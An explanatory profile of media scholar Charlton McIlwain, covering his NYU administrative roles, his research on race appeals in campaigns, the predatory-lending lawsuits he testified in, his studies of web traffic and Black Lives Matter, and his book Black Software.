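# Charlton McIlwain: career and work on race, media and computing

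## Who is Charlton McIlwain, and what posts has he held?

Charlton McIlwain (born 1971) is an American scholar of race, media and technology. He is a professor of media, culture, and communication at New York University (NYU) and one of its vice provosts, the senior administrators under the chief academic officer. He wrote *Black Software* (2019), a history of African Americans and computing, and co-wrote *Race Appeal* (2011), a study of how candidates use race in US election campaigns. In 2017 he founded the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, a research network on race and new technology.

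People interested in AI and race cite McIlwain mainly as a historian and social scientist. In *Statement by Charlton McIlwain* (2019), his written testimony for a US House of Representatives task force on AI, he said that he had begun studying racial discrimination in electoral politics almost twenty years earlier. He had spent the last ten of those years studying how internet platforms and automated systems affect the same racial dynamics. That background lets him compare current worries about AI with older ones, such as the warnings of Black labor and civil rights leaders in the 1960s about what automation would do to Black workers. He also writes about computing and marginalized communities for general readers, in publications including MIT Technology Review and the *Guardian*, according to *Charlton McIlwain*, a speaker profile from MIT Technology Review.

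Three terms recur in his work and posts. *Critical race lens* is his phrase for studying technology by asking about history, power and representation, instead of assuming that technology is neutral about race. *Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when automated rules or predictions produce unequal treatment or outcomes for a group, such as a racial group. *Public interest technology* is a movement among universities and foundations to design, use and govern technology for the public's benefit.

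### Education and academic ranks

McIlwain came to technology from psychology and communication rather than computer science. He earned a bachelor's degree in family psychology from Oklahoma Baptist University in 1994. He then earned a master's in human relations and a doctorate in communication from the University of Oklahoma, according to *Charlton McIlwain*, his faculty profile at NYU Steinhardt, the school of culture, education and human development that includes his department. NYU Humanities' *Charlton McIlwain* dates the doctorate to 2001.

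He has been at NYU since that same year, according to *Dreams of (Black) Tech Futures Past*, a Princeton University seminar notice. In his December 2019 testimony, McIlwain spoke of nineteen years on the faculty, one more than the dates suggest. He may have been counting academic years, since someone who started in fall 2001 would have been in a nineteenth year by fall 2019.

His promotions are harder to date. The NYU Humanities profile, which must be from 2011 or later because it includes *Race Appeal*, lists him as an associate professor and a faculty fellow. At that time he was still working on race and political campaigns, and had started to study digital media in racial justice activism. The New York public radio station WNYC still listed him as an associate professor in September 2016, when he appeared in a segment on how Black and white NYU students saw a presidential debate. He was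 a tenured full professor by December 2019, so he was promoted between those two dates.

He had already moved into administration. An older author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists him as both an associate professor and Steinhardt's associate dean for faculty development and diversity. By then he had published close to thirty journal articles and book chapters. Stella Flores, who held the deanship after him, writes in her *Message from Dr. Stella M. Flores* that Dean Dominic Brewer created the office in 2015, after faculty members asked for more attention to diversity and development. McIlwain was the first to hold the post, until 2017, so he had to work out what the office should do. At least one program he started there, Faculty First-Look for doctoral students, continued after he left the post.

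His next administrative post was the vice provostship, which he held by December 2019 and still holds.

### What the vice provost does

NYU's provost sets academic strategy, supervises the deans and allocates money according to academic priorities. Each vice provost oversees a portfolio of offices and serves as the link to particular schools and institutes, according to NYU's *Office of the Provost*. McIlwain's portfolio is the faculty. He helps NYU recruit and retain professors, and helps them advance. He works with many other offices to do this, including Research, Human Resources, Equal Opportunity and the NYU Libraries, according to the Princeton notice. Because he supports faculty in every field, only part of his job concerns technology.

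In the NYU provost's office, McIlwain works mainly through its Center for Faculty Advancement, which he leads. The center's Early Career Faculty Institute mentors newly appointed professors, whether on the tenure track or on continuing contracts. Its Mid-Career Faculty Initiative is for associate professors with at least seven years' tenure who want to become full professors. The center also has a laboratory that helps professors try virtual and augmented reality in their courses. Its Faculty Resource Network offers professional development to faculty and administrators from more than 50 colleges and universities around the country.

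McIlwain has added programs for people who are not yet professors or even college students. NYU's *Pathway Programs Aim to Match an Increasingly Diverse Student Body* (2023) credits him with rethinking how the Center for Faculty Advancement could help faculty bring about change at the university and across New York City. One result is the College & Career Lab, which at the time brought more than 200 of the city's middle and high school students to NYU for classes, workshops and professional development.

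Faculty First-Look is for students about to finish a doctorate or another terminal degree. McIlwain started it at NYU Steinhardt in 2017 because too few scholars from minority and underrepresented groups were applying for the school's faculty jobs. Its premise is that academic hiring has unwritten rules that candidates without well-placed advisers may never hear. Participants write résumés and cover letters, learn how to negotiate a salary, and do mock interviews. Steinhardt says each cohort has about 20 to 25 scholars and that more than 150 have taken part in total. Much of the program can be attended online so that parents and caregivers can take part, and Steinhardt pays the professors and former participants who act as mentors. NYU's graduate school of arts and science and its engineering school, Tandon, have since set up their own versions, and more are planned, including at the Shanghai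 and Abu Dhabi campuses.

It is harder to tell how well Faculty First-Look works. NYU Steinhardt reports very positive feedback, and some participants believe the program got them their faculty offers. They may be right, but the program is competitive, and the people it admits might have done well on the job market anyway. Comparing them with similar candidates who did not take part would give much better evidence. The program's spread to other NYU schools suggests that administrators there found the idea worth paying for.

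### The Alliance and the changing title

The NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology is the part of McIlwain's job closest to his own research. It brings together experts from across the university and partners in government and business to work on the ethical creation, use and governance of technology. Its staff belong to the Center for Faculty Advancement, and its research director is Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and NYU professor. The alliance lists about seventy advisers and associates, including machine-learning researchers, a large group of law professors, librarians, and people from the business and arts schools. This mix fits McIlwain's 2019 statement to Congress that technologists' "technical" fixes are not a complete solution when biased algorithms harm communities of color.

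McIlwain is also NYU's designee to the Public Interest Technology University Network, which the think tank New America and the Ford Foundation sponsor.

McIlwain's title at NYU has changed twice since 2019, and all three versions are still in circulation, which can make it look as if he holds several posts. The first was Vice Provost for Faculty Engagement and Development. *Robots on Wall Street* (2019), the House Financial Services Committee's staff memo for the hearing at which he testified, uses that title, and Data & Society (2022), a research organization whose board he leads, still used it in an announcement that October. By September 2023 NYU had switched to "faculty development, pathways, and public interest technology." The current title, Vice Provost for Faculty Engagement, Pathways & Public Interest Technology, appears in NYU's list of key people in the provost's office and in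 the Faculty Resource Network's *FRN Team*.

Two versions of a list of staff and speakers for the early-career program support this order. In the earlier one, NYU Center for Faculty Advancement's *ECFI Leadership*, McIlwain has his 2023 title and his colleague Clay Shirky is vice provost for educational technologies. In the later one, *ECFI/MCFI Presenters*, McIlwain has his current title and Shirky is vice provost for AI and technology in education, which is also Shirky's title in the provost's current list.

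McIlwain's duties probably changed less than the new wording of his title suggests. Data & Society's 2022 announcement already described him as overseeing the Alliance, when his title did not mention technology.

### Posts outside NYU

McIlwain's most important outside post is at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit that studies the social effects of data, automation and AI. The technology researcher danah boyd started it in 2013. McIlwain was a longtime adviser before he joined the board of directors in February 2021. He then served on the audit committee, became the board's secretary, and chaired the search for a new research director. In October 2022 the directors unanimously chose him to succeed boyd as president of the board. Data & Society's *Annual Report* for 2025 still lists him as president.

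As president of Data & Society's board, McIlwain leads the group that looks after the organization's integrity and strategic direction, oversees its finances and guides its leadership. The executive director, Janet Haven, runs the organization from day to day. McIlwain does not write its reports, so quoting one as his opinion would be a mistake. Data & Society says that it chooses its projects and methods, and decides what to publish, based solely on its own analysis and free of political or financial influence.

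The stated goal of Data & Society, which McIlwain helps to steer, is to shift power away from the technology industry and toward communities, movements and institutions that see ungoverned technology as a threat. In 2025 its researchers published policy briefs disputing what they regard as myths about AI, including the claim that it will make government more efficient, and argued against a ban on state AI laws. They also produced a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured studies of whom an automated system may affect and how. Data & Society and the New York Public Library held four public events on AI that drew thousands of people.

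Charitable donors provide all the funding for this work, and Data & Society acknowledges that relying on them could compromise its independence. It has a policy on which gifts to accept. The Ford Foundation supports both Data & Society and the university network in which McIlwain represents NYU. This overlap reflects how few funders support much of the field and is not a sign of impropriety.

He also has two smaller roles. He sits on the advisory board of Just Tech, a program on technology and social justice at the nonprofit Social Science Research Council. In 2020 he was on the committee that selected the winners of Just Tech's rapid-response grants on Covid-19, according to the council's *Charlton McIlwain*. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is a body of researchers who assess threats to the supply of reliable information, and its *Charlton McIlwain* lists him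 as co-chair of its ethics committee.

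## What did he study before he turned to computing?

McIlwain's first two books are about death. *Death in Black & White: Death, Ritual and Family Ecology* (2003) is about how Black and white families mark a death, a subject that suited his training in family psychology and communication. *When Death Goes Pop* (2005) is about death in popular culture and what happens to communities when death becomes a subject for the media.

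His next project, on election campaigns, combined race and media. He worked on it with Stephen Caliendo, a political scientist at North Central College in Illinois. They edited *The Routledge Companion to Race and Ethnicity* and then wrote *Race Appeal*, which won the American Political Science Association's Ralph J. Bunche Award in 2012.

### Race appeals in campaigns

A race appeal is a campaign message that uses words or images about race, openly or by suggestion, to influence voters. In *Race Appeal*, McIlwain and Caliendo (2011) studied who makes such appeals, what they look like and how voters react. They concentrated on federal elections in which a candidate belonged to a racial minority, which let them study both the appeals these candidates make and the attacks they face.

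For the book, McIlwain and Caliendo counted positive and negative race appeals in campaign ads going back to the 1970s, and measured how often newspapers had put race at the center of stories about minority candidates since the early 1990s. They also ran experiments on voters and wrote case studies of campaigns.

Researchers who count race appeals need rules for what qualifies as one. Explicit appeals are easy to identify because the script contains a racial noun such as "Black" or "white." Implicit appeals use coded phrases such as "inner city," or only a picture, so the person coding the ad has to judge what viewers will take from it. Appeals can also be negative, disparaging a minority group to win over voters who are hostile to it, or positive, courting a group's own members.

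A well-known television ad from the 1988 presidential election shows why the pictures matter. It attacked the Democratic candidate, Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis, with a photograph of Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on a weekend pass from one of the state's prisons. The narrator talked about crime and never mentioned race. Coders would find the ad's negative, implicit race appeal only if they coded the photograph as well as the script.

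In *Is the audience where the ad runs mostly white*, an op-ed in the *Christian Science Monitor*, McIlwain and Caliendo argued that a mostly white audience makes a racist message more likely to succeed, but does not guarantee it. They cited a poll in which white people who lived among few or no African Americans were more likely to express uneasiness about them than white people in more diverse communities. The same ad could therefore be a bigger problem in one town than in another.

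### Implicit messages and minority candidates

In 2001, the political scientist Tali Mendelberg had made the most influential argument about ads like the Horton one. *Countering Implicit Appeals* recounts that she defined an implicit appeal as one with a subtle but recognizable racial reference, most easily a visual one. She argued that implicit appeals work better than explicit ones because most white Americans believe in racial equality, at least in principle, and reject messages they recognize as racist. A message that brings race to mind without naming it can still stir up racial resentment, because viewers don't notice that they are responding to race. If this is right, an implicit appeal should lose much of its power once someone points it out.

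Mendelberg's theory is mainly about white voters. McIlwain and Caliendo also studied Black voters and found that the two groups respond very differently to race-based messages and to the candidates who use them. A racist message that wins a candidate some white votes may also lose Black votes, so whether it works overall depends on who lives in the district.

McIlwain and Caliendo also studied what happens when minority candidates appeal to race themselves. One such appeal is to racial authenticity, the claim that a candidate truly belongs to a community and can be trusted to represent it. They called this strategy fruitless, although it seems like an obvious one, especially for a Black candidate facing a Black opponent. If they are right, minority candidates cannot count on offsetting a racist attack by stressing their own identity.

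Minority candidates do not fully control how much race features in their campaigns, because reporters can focus on it even when the candidates' ads don't mention it. McIlwain and Caliendo examined how newspapers framed the campaigns of Black, Latino and Asian American candidates, with closer studies of Harold Ford Jr. of Tennessee, Mel Martinez of Florida and Artur Davis of Alabama. Other chapters of their book cover issue ads on immigration in the 2006 election and Barack Obama's 2008 campaign.

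### How good is the evidence?

Academic reviewers liked the book. Michael Tesler, in *Political Communication*, called it the most comprehensive account so far of the racialized communications that candidates of color encounter. Katherine Tate, in *Perspectives on Politics*, praised its careful definition of a racialized campaign. She said its answer to whether America had become "post-racial" was yes and no, because voters dislike racial appeals but politicians keep making them.

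That combination needs explaining, since politicians do not usually persist with things voters dislike. One explanation, from Mendelberg's theory, is that voters dislike the appeals they notice but miss the effective ones. Another is that an appeal can offend most people and still be worth making if it moves a small group of undecided voters. Politicians could also simply be wrong about what works. J. Michael Bitzer, reviewing the book in *Choice*, suggested that its most important contribution was probably the questions it left for future researchers, and this seems like a good example.

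The methods in *Race Appeal* make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Counting ads shows how common race appeals are, but not whether they change any votes. An experiment can isolate the effect of a single ad, but its participants see the ad outside a real campaign, where opponents and reporters would respond to it. Even together, these methods cannot establish that a particular ad decided a particular election. The book is also limited by its focus on minority candidates, since the most famous race appeal in modern politics came from a contest between two white candidates, Dukakis and George H. W. Bush.

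Later researchers have used the book mostly for its counts. *Countering Implicit Appeals* cites it as evidence that implicit appeals are common in US elections, but cites other studies as evidence that they reduce support for their targets. Stephens-Dougan also studied minority candidates. In *Race to the Bottom*, she argues that politicians of both parties and all racial backgrounds use negative racial appeals to reassure racially moderate and conservative white voters.

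### Barkley v. United Homes

McIlwain's research on race appeals led to work as an expert witness in two federal lawsuits in Brooklyn. In his 2019 testimony to Congress, he said that both concerned mortgage lenders who had targeted Black and Latino homebuyers with predatory loans. That is broadly right, but the main defendant in *Barkley v. United Homes* was a property developer, and the plaintiffs in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant* already owned their homes and were refinancing.

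*Barkley* combined six lawsuits against Yaron Hershco, his United Homes companies and several of their business partners. The plaintiffs alleged that Hershco's companies bought run-down houses in mostly minority neighborhoods, made superficial repairs, and used racially targeted marketing to sell the houses at inflated prices to inexperienced minority buyers. Sandra Barkley, for example, paid $359,000 for a house that the plaintiffs' appraiser valued at $235,000, according to the trial judge's ruling after the verdict (Matsumoto, 2012, *Barkley v. Olympia Mortgage Company et al*). The companies also steered buyers to lawyers and lenders who took part in the scheme.

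A seller can defraud people of any race, but race became important to the case because another judge, Raymond Dearie, allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the predatory practices were themselves a form of racial discrimination. Sterk (2007) explained in *Race Discrimination and Mortgage Fraud* that this strategy was appealing because it could get fraud victims into federal court, with a chance of triple damages and attorneys' fees. An expert on racial messages would have been most useful for this part of the case.

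The plaintiffs lost the discrimination claim. In June 2011, after a three-week trial, the jury found Hershco, his companies and the lender Olympia liable for fraud, conspiracy and deceptive business practices, but not for discrimination. The award was over $1 million, according to Legal Services NYC's *Federal Jury Finds Lender Fraud* (2011), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Matsumoto refused to overturn the verdict. Her ruling discusses the plaintiffs' experts on house values and on Hershco's finances but does not mention McIlwain. That is unsurprising, since Hershco had won on discrimination and was challenging the claims he had lost.

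The court also granted a permanent injunction and awarded the plaintiffs about $2.48 million in legal fees and costs, as the docket in Justia's *Barklay v. Olympia Mortgage Company et al* shows. The federal appeals court upheld the verdict in full in January 2014, according to Legal Services NYC's *Court of Appeals Upholds Jury Verdict in Landmark Predatory Lending Lawsuit* (2014).

The buyers clearly won *Barkley*, but the case is weak support for the claim of racial targeting. The verdict doesn't show whether the jury thought the marketing had nothing to do with race, or thought it did but found that the evidence fell short of the legal standard.

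### Saint-Jean v. Emigrant

The targeting claim did much better in *Saint-Jean*. That case was about "reverse redlining," in which lenders offer minority neighborhoods credit on unfair terms instead of refusing them credit, as in redlining.

Eight Black homeowners in New York City sued Emigrant, a bank and its mortgage company, over its STAR NINA ("no income, no asset") loans. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Jean Robert Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortg. Co., Inc. et al* (2025), Emigrant did not check whether borrowers could afford the payments. It required a credit score below 600 and a home worth roughly twice the loan. If a borrower fell behind, the interest rate rose to 18%. Emigrant could make money on a loan that failed because the house was worth enough to cover the debt, the extra interest and the legal costs.

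Felipe Howell, a retiree in Queens, owed only $6,000 on his $430,000 house. In February 2008 he borrowed $200,750 to build a rental unit, but he could not afford the monthly payments of about $1,800. Emigrant foreclosed and bought the house for $1,000 in August 2009. Howell got nothing from the sale. His case was extreme, but defaults on these loans were common. Nearly 50% defaulted, against an industry norm of 3 to 6%, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2023), a federal regulator that filed a brief supporting the homeowners.

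The homeowners then had to connect the loans to race. STAR NINA loans made up 23% of Emigrant's refinancing loans in areas where at most 10% of residents were Black or Latino, and 45% in areas where at least 80% were. A separate analysis found that the racial pattern persisted after controlling for credit scores and other factors. Emigrant's vice chairman had written in a 2006 email that STAR NINA loans made up 70% of its loans to Black borrowers that year and 48% of its loans to white borrowers.

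The evidence closest to McIlwain's expertise is about advertising. The Second Circuit noted that from 2005 to 2008, Emigrant spent $102,734, or 76% of its advertising budget, in four newspapers with mainly Black or Hispanic readers. It devoted 82% of its advertising spending to newspapers that circulated in areas where more than 80% of people were Black or Hispanic. Black or Hispanic families appeared in 96% of the images. Judging from his field and his own account of the case, McIlwain probably contributed to this analysis, but the court and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau both gave these figures without naming the witness behind them.

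The analysis, whoever did it, examines which racial group a mortgage ad is meant for, as *Race Appeal* does with campaign ads. The picture alone doesn't settle this, because a Black face in an attack ad may be there to frighten white voters, while a Black family in a mortgage ad in *Caribbean Life* is there to attract Black readers. Emigrant's head of marketing confirmed that the mortgage ad had this purpose. Relman Colfax's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed for the homeowners, quotes testimony that Emigrant used minority models to present an "ethnic image" to readers of "ethnic" publications.

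This is race-targeted advertising, which is aimed at, or delivered mainly to, people of a particular racial group. It is not necessarily harmful. A bank that advertised good loans in the same newspapers might help undo the effects of redlining. The homeowners' case depended both on the loans being predatory and on who the ads were for.

The advertising figures are better evidence of what Emigrant wanted than of what caused the racial gap in its lending, because they imply a total budget of only about $135,000 over four years, and brokers sold nearly all the loans. The 82% and 96% figures also overlap, since a company that advertises in Black and Hispanic newspapers will naturally put Black and Hispanic families in its ads. The drop in spending after the loan program ended is more telling. Emigrant dropped the program in 2008, after state regulators criticized the 18% rate, and spent just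 $200 in the four newspapers over the next two years. The financial crisis might have cut its mortgage advertising anyway, but probably not by that much.

In 2016 a jury found that Emigrant had discriminated, and awarded $950,000. Relman Colfax's *Combating Predatory Lending in New York City* calls this the first reverse redlining case tried in federal court, although the *Barkley* jury had considered related claims five years earlier. The judge could not tell what the award was based on and ordered a new trial on damages alone. A second jury awarded $722,044 to four of the homeowners and $1 each to the other four, whose foreclosures were still in progress.

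The jury's finding does not settle whether Emigrant deliberately targeted Black and Latino borrowers. The homeowners had argued both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a policy disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whatever its intent. Relman Colfax acknowledged that the verdict form had no question about which theory jurors accepted. The advertising evidence bears mainly on intent, so it could have influenced the jury a great deal or very little.

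Emigrant argued on appeal that the homeowners had sued too late, that the judge had misinstructed the jury, and that two of the homeowners had signed away their claims. It did not contest the advertising analysis. The Second Circuit rejected all three arguments in February 2025. Because it was reviewing a jury verdict, it read the trial evidence in the homeowners' favor and did not test the advertising figures itself. Judge Michael Park dissented because he thought the claims were too late and the instructions had not made clear that the harm to minority borrowers must be disproportionate. The Supreme Court declined to hear Emigrant's appeal in January 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), which ended almost fifteen years of litigation and left the $722,044 award in place.

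## How did he come to study computing, and what did he find?

Around 2005 or 2006, before he began to study the internet, McIlwain and a colleague started a blog called This Week in Race to bring scholarly ideas to a wider public. His research was still on race in election campaigns. He describes the blog as one of the first by academics. Over the next few years he noticed that the people he was talking to about race were doing their own work online, as he recalls in *Black Participation in the Development of Digital Spaces* (2023), an interview for Just Tech.

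By about 2010 McIlwain had turned to studying the medium itself. He wanted to know whether the structure of digital platforms produces racial inequality, and was surprised by how little research he found. Most earlier work was about who had internet access, or about how people portrayed race and expressed racism online. He was looking for something that could disadvantage a group even if no individual user or site owner was prejudiced.

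The killing of Trayvon Martin, the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, and Black Lives Matter followed soon afterwards, and McIlwain also began to study how activists use digital media. He published major work on both subjects in 2016.

### Is web traffic segregated?

In *Racial formation, inequality and the political economy of web traffic*, McIlwain (2016) treated websites a little like neighborhoods. Much of the harm of residential segregation comes from separating people from land, schools and other valuable resources. Websites gain value from visitors, so he asked whether audiences also divide along racial lines as they move between sites.

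He started with 56 sites from a "Top Black Sites" list by Alexa, a company that measured web traffic, and built two networks around them. The first consisted of hyperlinks, which show where site owners try to send their readers. He collected these with a web crawler called VOSON and, after dropping sites with fewer than two connections, had 961 sites and 3,034 links. The second network showed where people actually went, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb on the sites visitors came from and went to next. After similar filtering, it had 3,233 sites and 15,884 links.

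McIlwain then labeled each site "racial" or "nonracial." He explained in an article for The Conversation that he counted a site as racial if its producers had put terms such as "african american," "hispanic" or "racism" in its metatags, the descriptions that search engines read. Finally, he compared the number of links of each kind with the number expected by chance.

| Network | Link between | Chance prediction | Observed |
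|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperlinks | Two nonracial sites | 1,129 | 977 |
| Hyperlinks | A racial and a nonracial site | 1,385 | 1,467 |
| Hyperlinks | Two racial sites | 423 | 493 |
| Visitors' movements | Two nonracial sites | 11,127 | 12,475 |
| Visitors' movements | A racial and a nonracial site | 3,306 | 2,118 |
| Visitors' movements | Two racial sites | 245 | 85 |

None of the differences in the hyperlink network were statistically significant, so site owners did not seem to be steering readers by race. All three differences in visitors' movements were significant, with 36% fewer connections between racial and nonracial sites than expected by chance. McIlwain concluded that people navigate the web in a racially segregated way.

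The last row of the table is a problem for this conclusion. McIlwain wrote that visitors to racial sites go on to other racial sites more often than chance would predict, but his table shows 85 such moves, about a third of the 245 predicted. He probably did not just swap the two numbers, because the predicted and observed totals are both 14,678 and would no longer match if he had. The table is therefore more likely to be right than the text.

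McIlwain defined a segregated pattern as one in which each group of sites connects mainly within itself. In his data only the nonracial sites do this. Racial sites have fewer connections than expected with sites of either kind, which looks more like neglect than like two separate communities. In The Conversation he left out the low number of connections among racial sites and said that users were going out of their way to visit nonracial sites, a description that fits his findings better than segregation does.

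McIlwain tested some other explanations. Visitors' movements did not divide significantly by content category, such as news, business or entertainment, which makes race a more likely explanation. But he tested only five broad categories, and two sites in the same category can be about very different things.

Nonracial sites also scored higher on MozRank, a measure of a site's prominence, averaging 4.5 to 4.2, a small but statistically significant difference. In The Conversation, McIlwain described this as a difference in search ranking and argued that users and search engines together give nonracial sites an advantage that approximates structural racism. Search engines probably matter, since by his account people go directly to the web's top sites only about a third of the time. But he did not measure how much of the pattern came from search engines and how much from users' choices.

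McIlwain came closest to showing that Google ranked a site lower because of race when he searched for "news" and "black news." The Black news site The Root was not among the 368 results for "news," but it was in the top three for "black news." This shows that Google associated the site with race, but not that it ranked the site lower for that reason, because any specialized outlet would struggle to compete with the largest news organizations for a word like "news."

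The study also has no data on the race of any user. Its labels depend on the words in a site's metatags, so a Black-owned site with a mostly Black audience would count as nonracial if its metatags contained no racial terms. Nor does the study show that a lower ranking harms a site. McIlwain acknowledged in the journal article that his evidence was not conclusive, and that researchers still had to find out what badly ranked sites and their owners lose.

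### Beyond the Hashtags

McIlwain's study of activists was much larger. *Beyond the Hashtags* (Freelon, McIlwain and Clark, 2016) examined how Black Lives Matter used online media in its first year of national attention. Deen Freelon was a communication scholar at American University and Meredith Clark a journalism scholar at the University of North Texas. The three researchers bought all 40.8 million public, undeleted tweets from June 2014 through May 2015 that contained any of 45 keywords about police killings of unarmed Black people. They also interviewed 40 activists and allies and mapped the links between 1,243 websites. McIlwain probably did much of the web analysis, since it used the same crawler as his traffic study.

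One finding is that the hashtag #Blacklivesmatter existed long before it stood for a movement. The activists Alicia Garza, Patrisse Cullors and Opal Tometi created it in July 2013, after a jury acquitted the man who had killed Trayvon Martin. Only 48 public tweets used it in June 2014, compared with 52,288 in August, when a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson.

Activists' posts were essential to spreading Brown's story nationally, and protesters could generally circulate their own accounts of events on Twitter without relying on mainstream news outlets. On the wider web, however, the news media helped them a lot. News sites made up 59% of the network that Freelon and colleagues mapped, and more than 75% of the sites directly connected to BlackLivesMatter.com. The median age of the sites was 15 years, so a very young organization was getting exposure through well-established sites.

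The researchers found that young Black users often tweeted about police brutality, but mostly posted memorials and dark humor instead of demands for justice, and had few ties to the activists. Three women had created the hashtag, but only one of the ten most mentioned or retweeted users was a woman, the activist Johnetta Elzie. The researchers could not find any trait shared by the deaths that got the most attention, so they could offer activists little advice about which cases to emphasize.

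Most surprisingly, some conservatives said police might have killed Eric Garner and Walter Scott unjustly. Videos of the two deaths persuaded them, not the activists' arguments. Freelon and colleagues still gave the movement some credit, because these conservatives would probably not have been discussing the cases without it.

All three researchers said openly that they shared the movement's core concerns, and they were cautious about how much it owed to the internet. They wrote that whether Black Lives Matter could have achieved as much without online media was "ultimately unanswerable." McIlwain has since been bolder in a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *The Prehistory of Black Twitter with Charlton McIlwain*. He recalled activists insisting that their movement was about organizing, not the internet, and he would answer that they could not have done it even five years earlier.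 That seems plausible to me as a guess about timing, but he and his co-authors had said nobody could test this kind of claim.

### How *Black Software* became a history

*Black Software* began as an attempt to find out where Black Lives Matter had come from. McIlwain expected to go back only to about 1994 or 1995, when the internet was opening to the public. He asked everyone he interviewed when they had first gone online, and the answers were what he expected until William Murrell said about 1978.

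Murrell's answer persuaded McIlwain that he had started the story too late. He moved the beginning back to the early 1960s, when the civil rights movement was at its height and modern computing was maturing. The book was now different from the one he had pitched to his publisher. It also required him to work in archives and tell a story, which he had not been trained to do as a social scientist used to testing hypotheses. In Data & Society's talk *Black Software*, he said that he eventually put his own explanations in the background so that readers could hear from people they had not heard from before.

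The interviews also changed his view of the "digital divide," the usual 1990s term for unequal access to computers and the internet. McIlwain said in the talk that 5.2 million African Americans had a computer at home in 1995, compared with 40 million white people, and that talking only about the divide had erased these Black computer owners. The figure shows that they were not a tiny group, but it is weaker evidence for his statement in the Just Tech interview that millions of Black people were online in the early 1990s, because many home computers were not connected to any network.

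### Black builders and users

The first of the book's two stories is about Black people who built and used computer technology for their own purposes. Murrell owned a computer store in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He sold what he called "black software," including clip art of Black people at a time when most clip art showed only white people. His supplier was Kamal Al-Mansour, the creator of CPTime, who had worked on technology transfer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Al-Mansour had seen a professor on television describe a software package called Culture that featured Rembrandt but nothing from Africa, and decided to make something better. McIlwain could not establish which of the two men coined the term "black software."

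AfroNet was a network exclusively for Black users that operated in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It ran on bulletin board systems, computers that people dialed into over the phone to leave messages and files, and it connected users across the United States and in Canada. Its members included firefighters, police officers, teachers and motorcycle enthusiasts. Few had been to college, other than some who had attended community colleges or technical schools, and many had learned about computers by reading the manual after their first attempts failed.

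David Ellington and Malcolm CasSelle built NetNoir as a business, offering a Black-focused service on America Online. CompuServe planned a competitor called GO AFRO. Ellington told McIlwain that he wanted to make money and that doing well himself was the best way to help his community. Another pioneer, who had studied at Georgia Tech, cared more about serving the community directly, and the two had hardly spoken for twenty years.

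Most of this had ended by the late 1990s. The people McIlwain interviewed usually blamed a lack of capital. Ken Granderson, for example, had studied at MIT and started an internet business in Boston, but Black technologists like him lacked the connections that led to investors. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but determining how large would require comparing these ventures with similar white-owned ones, since many early internet businesses failed and the open web also hurt America Online and CompuServe. McIlwain adds that the internet grew until big general platforms could absorb smaller communities.

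He also left out BlackPlanet, a Black social network launched in 1999, although he calls it extremely influential. He said he found its story late, when the book was already becoming hard to manage, and wanted to use the space for a woman's story in a book mostly about men. That is understandable, but the omission makes the decline look more complete than it was.

The book's subtitle links AfroNet to Black Lives Matter, and the connection is partly one of style. McIlwain sees a "straight line" from AfroNet to Black Twitter in the short, playful messages and the assumption that everyone present gets the references. He has more trouble finding a political connection. He went into the interviews with "a very political lens," he says, but most AfroNet members just wanted to meet other Black people. The entrepreneurs of the 1990s, by his account, mainly wanted to make a profit.

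### Computers against Black protest

The second story is about how governments and companies used computing against Black communities. Four days before President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act in August 1965, his labor secretary, W. Willard Wirtz, warned that civil rights and automation were on a collision course. McIlwain named this half of the book "Collision Course." He makes its argument most strongly in *Computerize the Race Problem?* (2020), where he writes that the builders of early computers conspired with industry and government to make racial justice activists the problem the machines would solve.

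His best-known example is the Simulmatics Corporation, an early data science company. He told its story to a wider audience in *Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way*, an essay MIT Technology Review published on June 3, 2020, nine days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. In McIlwain's account, the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool offered to help John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign win back Black voters by using data from earlier elections to predict which policies would appeal to them. McIlwain writes that Pool started Simulmatics and that his plan succeeded.

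Johnson set up the Kerner Commission to find the causes of the 1967 riots, and the commission hired Simulmatics for what was officially a study of the news media. Teams of three went into the affected cities and interviewed Black residents in places such as barbershops and churches. They asked about news coverage, but also about how people had moved around during the unrest and whom they had talked to. They collected data on toll booths, gas station sales and bus routes as well. McIlwain says the real aim was to trace how information flowed during protests, identify the influential people and remove the leaders.

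He concedes that Simulmatics did not directly achieve this, but argues that by the end of the 1960s "this kind of information" had helped create computerized criminal justice systems, which laid the foundation for racial profiling and predictive policing. In 2020, he feared that police would do something similar with technology for tracking Covid-19. His advice was to stop treating Black people as the problem when the problem is crime or disease, because otherwise designers will build tools to control Black people.

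### How much did Simulmatics achieve?

The historian Jill Lepore published *If Then*, a book about Simulmatics, a few months after McIlwain's essay. She also thinks the company's history is a warning for today, but its accomplishments are much less impressive in her account than in his.

They differ first on who started it. In Data & Society's *We Don't Want the Program* (2020), Lepore said the founder was Ed Greenfield, an advertising man and strong supporter of civil rights who recruited scientists to build an election simulator. Pool was an important early member.

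It is also doubtful that Simulmatics won the election for Kennedy. Its program sorted voters into 480 types. Lepore (2020), in *Scientists Use Big Data to Sway Elections and Predict Riots*, an essay in Nature, notes that the company recommended several things that helped Kennedy, including his support for civil rights, but he may have done them for other reasons. According to GPB's *If Then*, a review of Lepore's book, Simulmatics wrote three reports for the campaign, and much of their advice was already commonplace among Kennedy's advisers. The Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* states plainly that people overstated the effect. McIlwain's essay mistakenly takes the company's success at face value.

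Simulmatics did even worse with riots. Lepore wrote in Nature that it tried and failed to build a machine to predict them for the Johnson administration. By the mid-1960s the company did not have enough data for most of its projects, and computers were too slow and expensive. It filed for bankruptcy in 1970.

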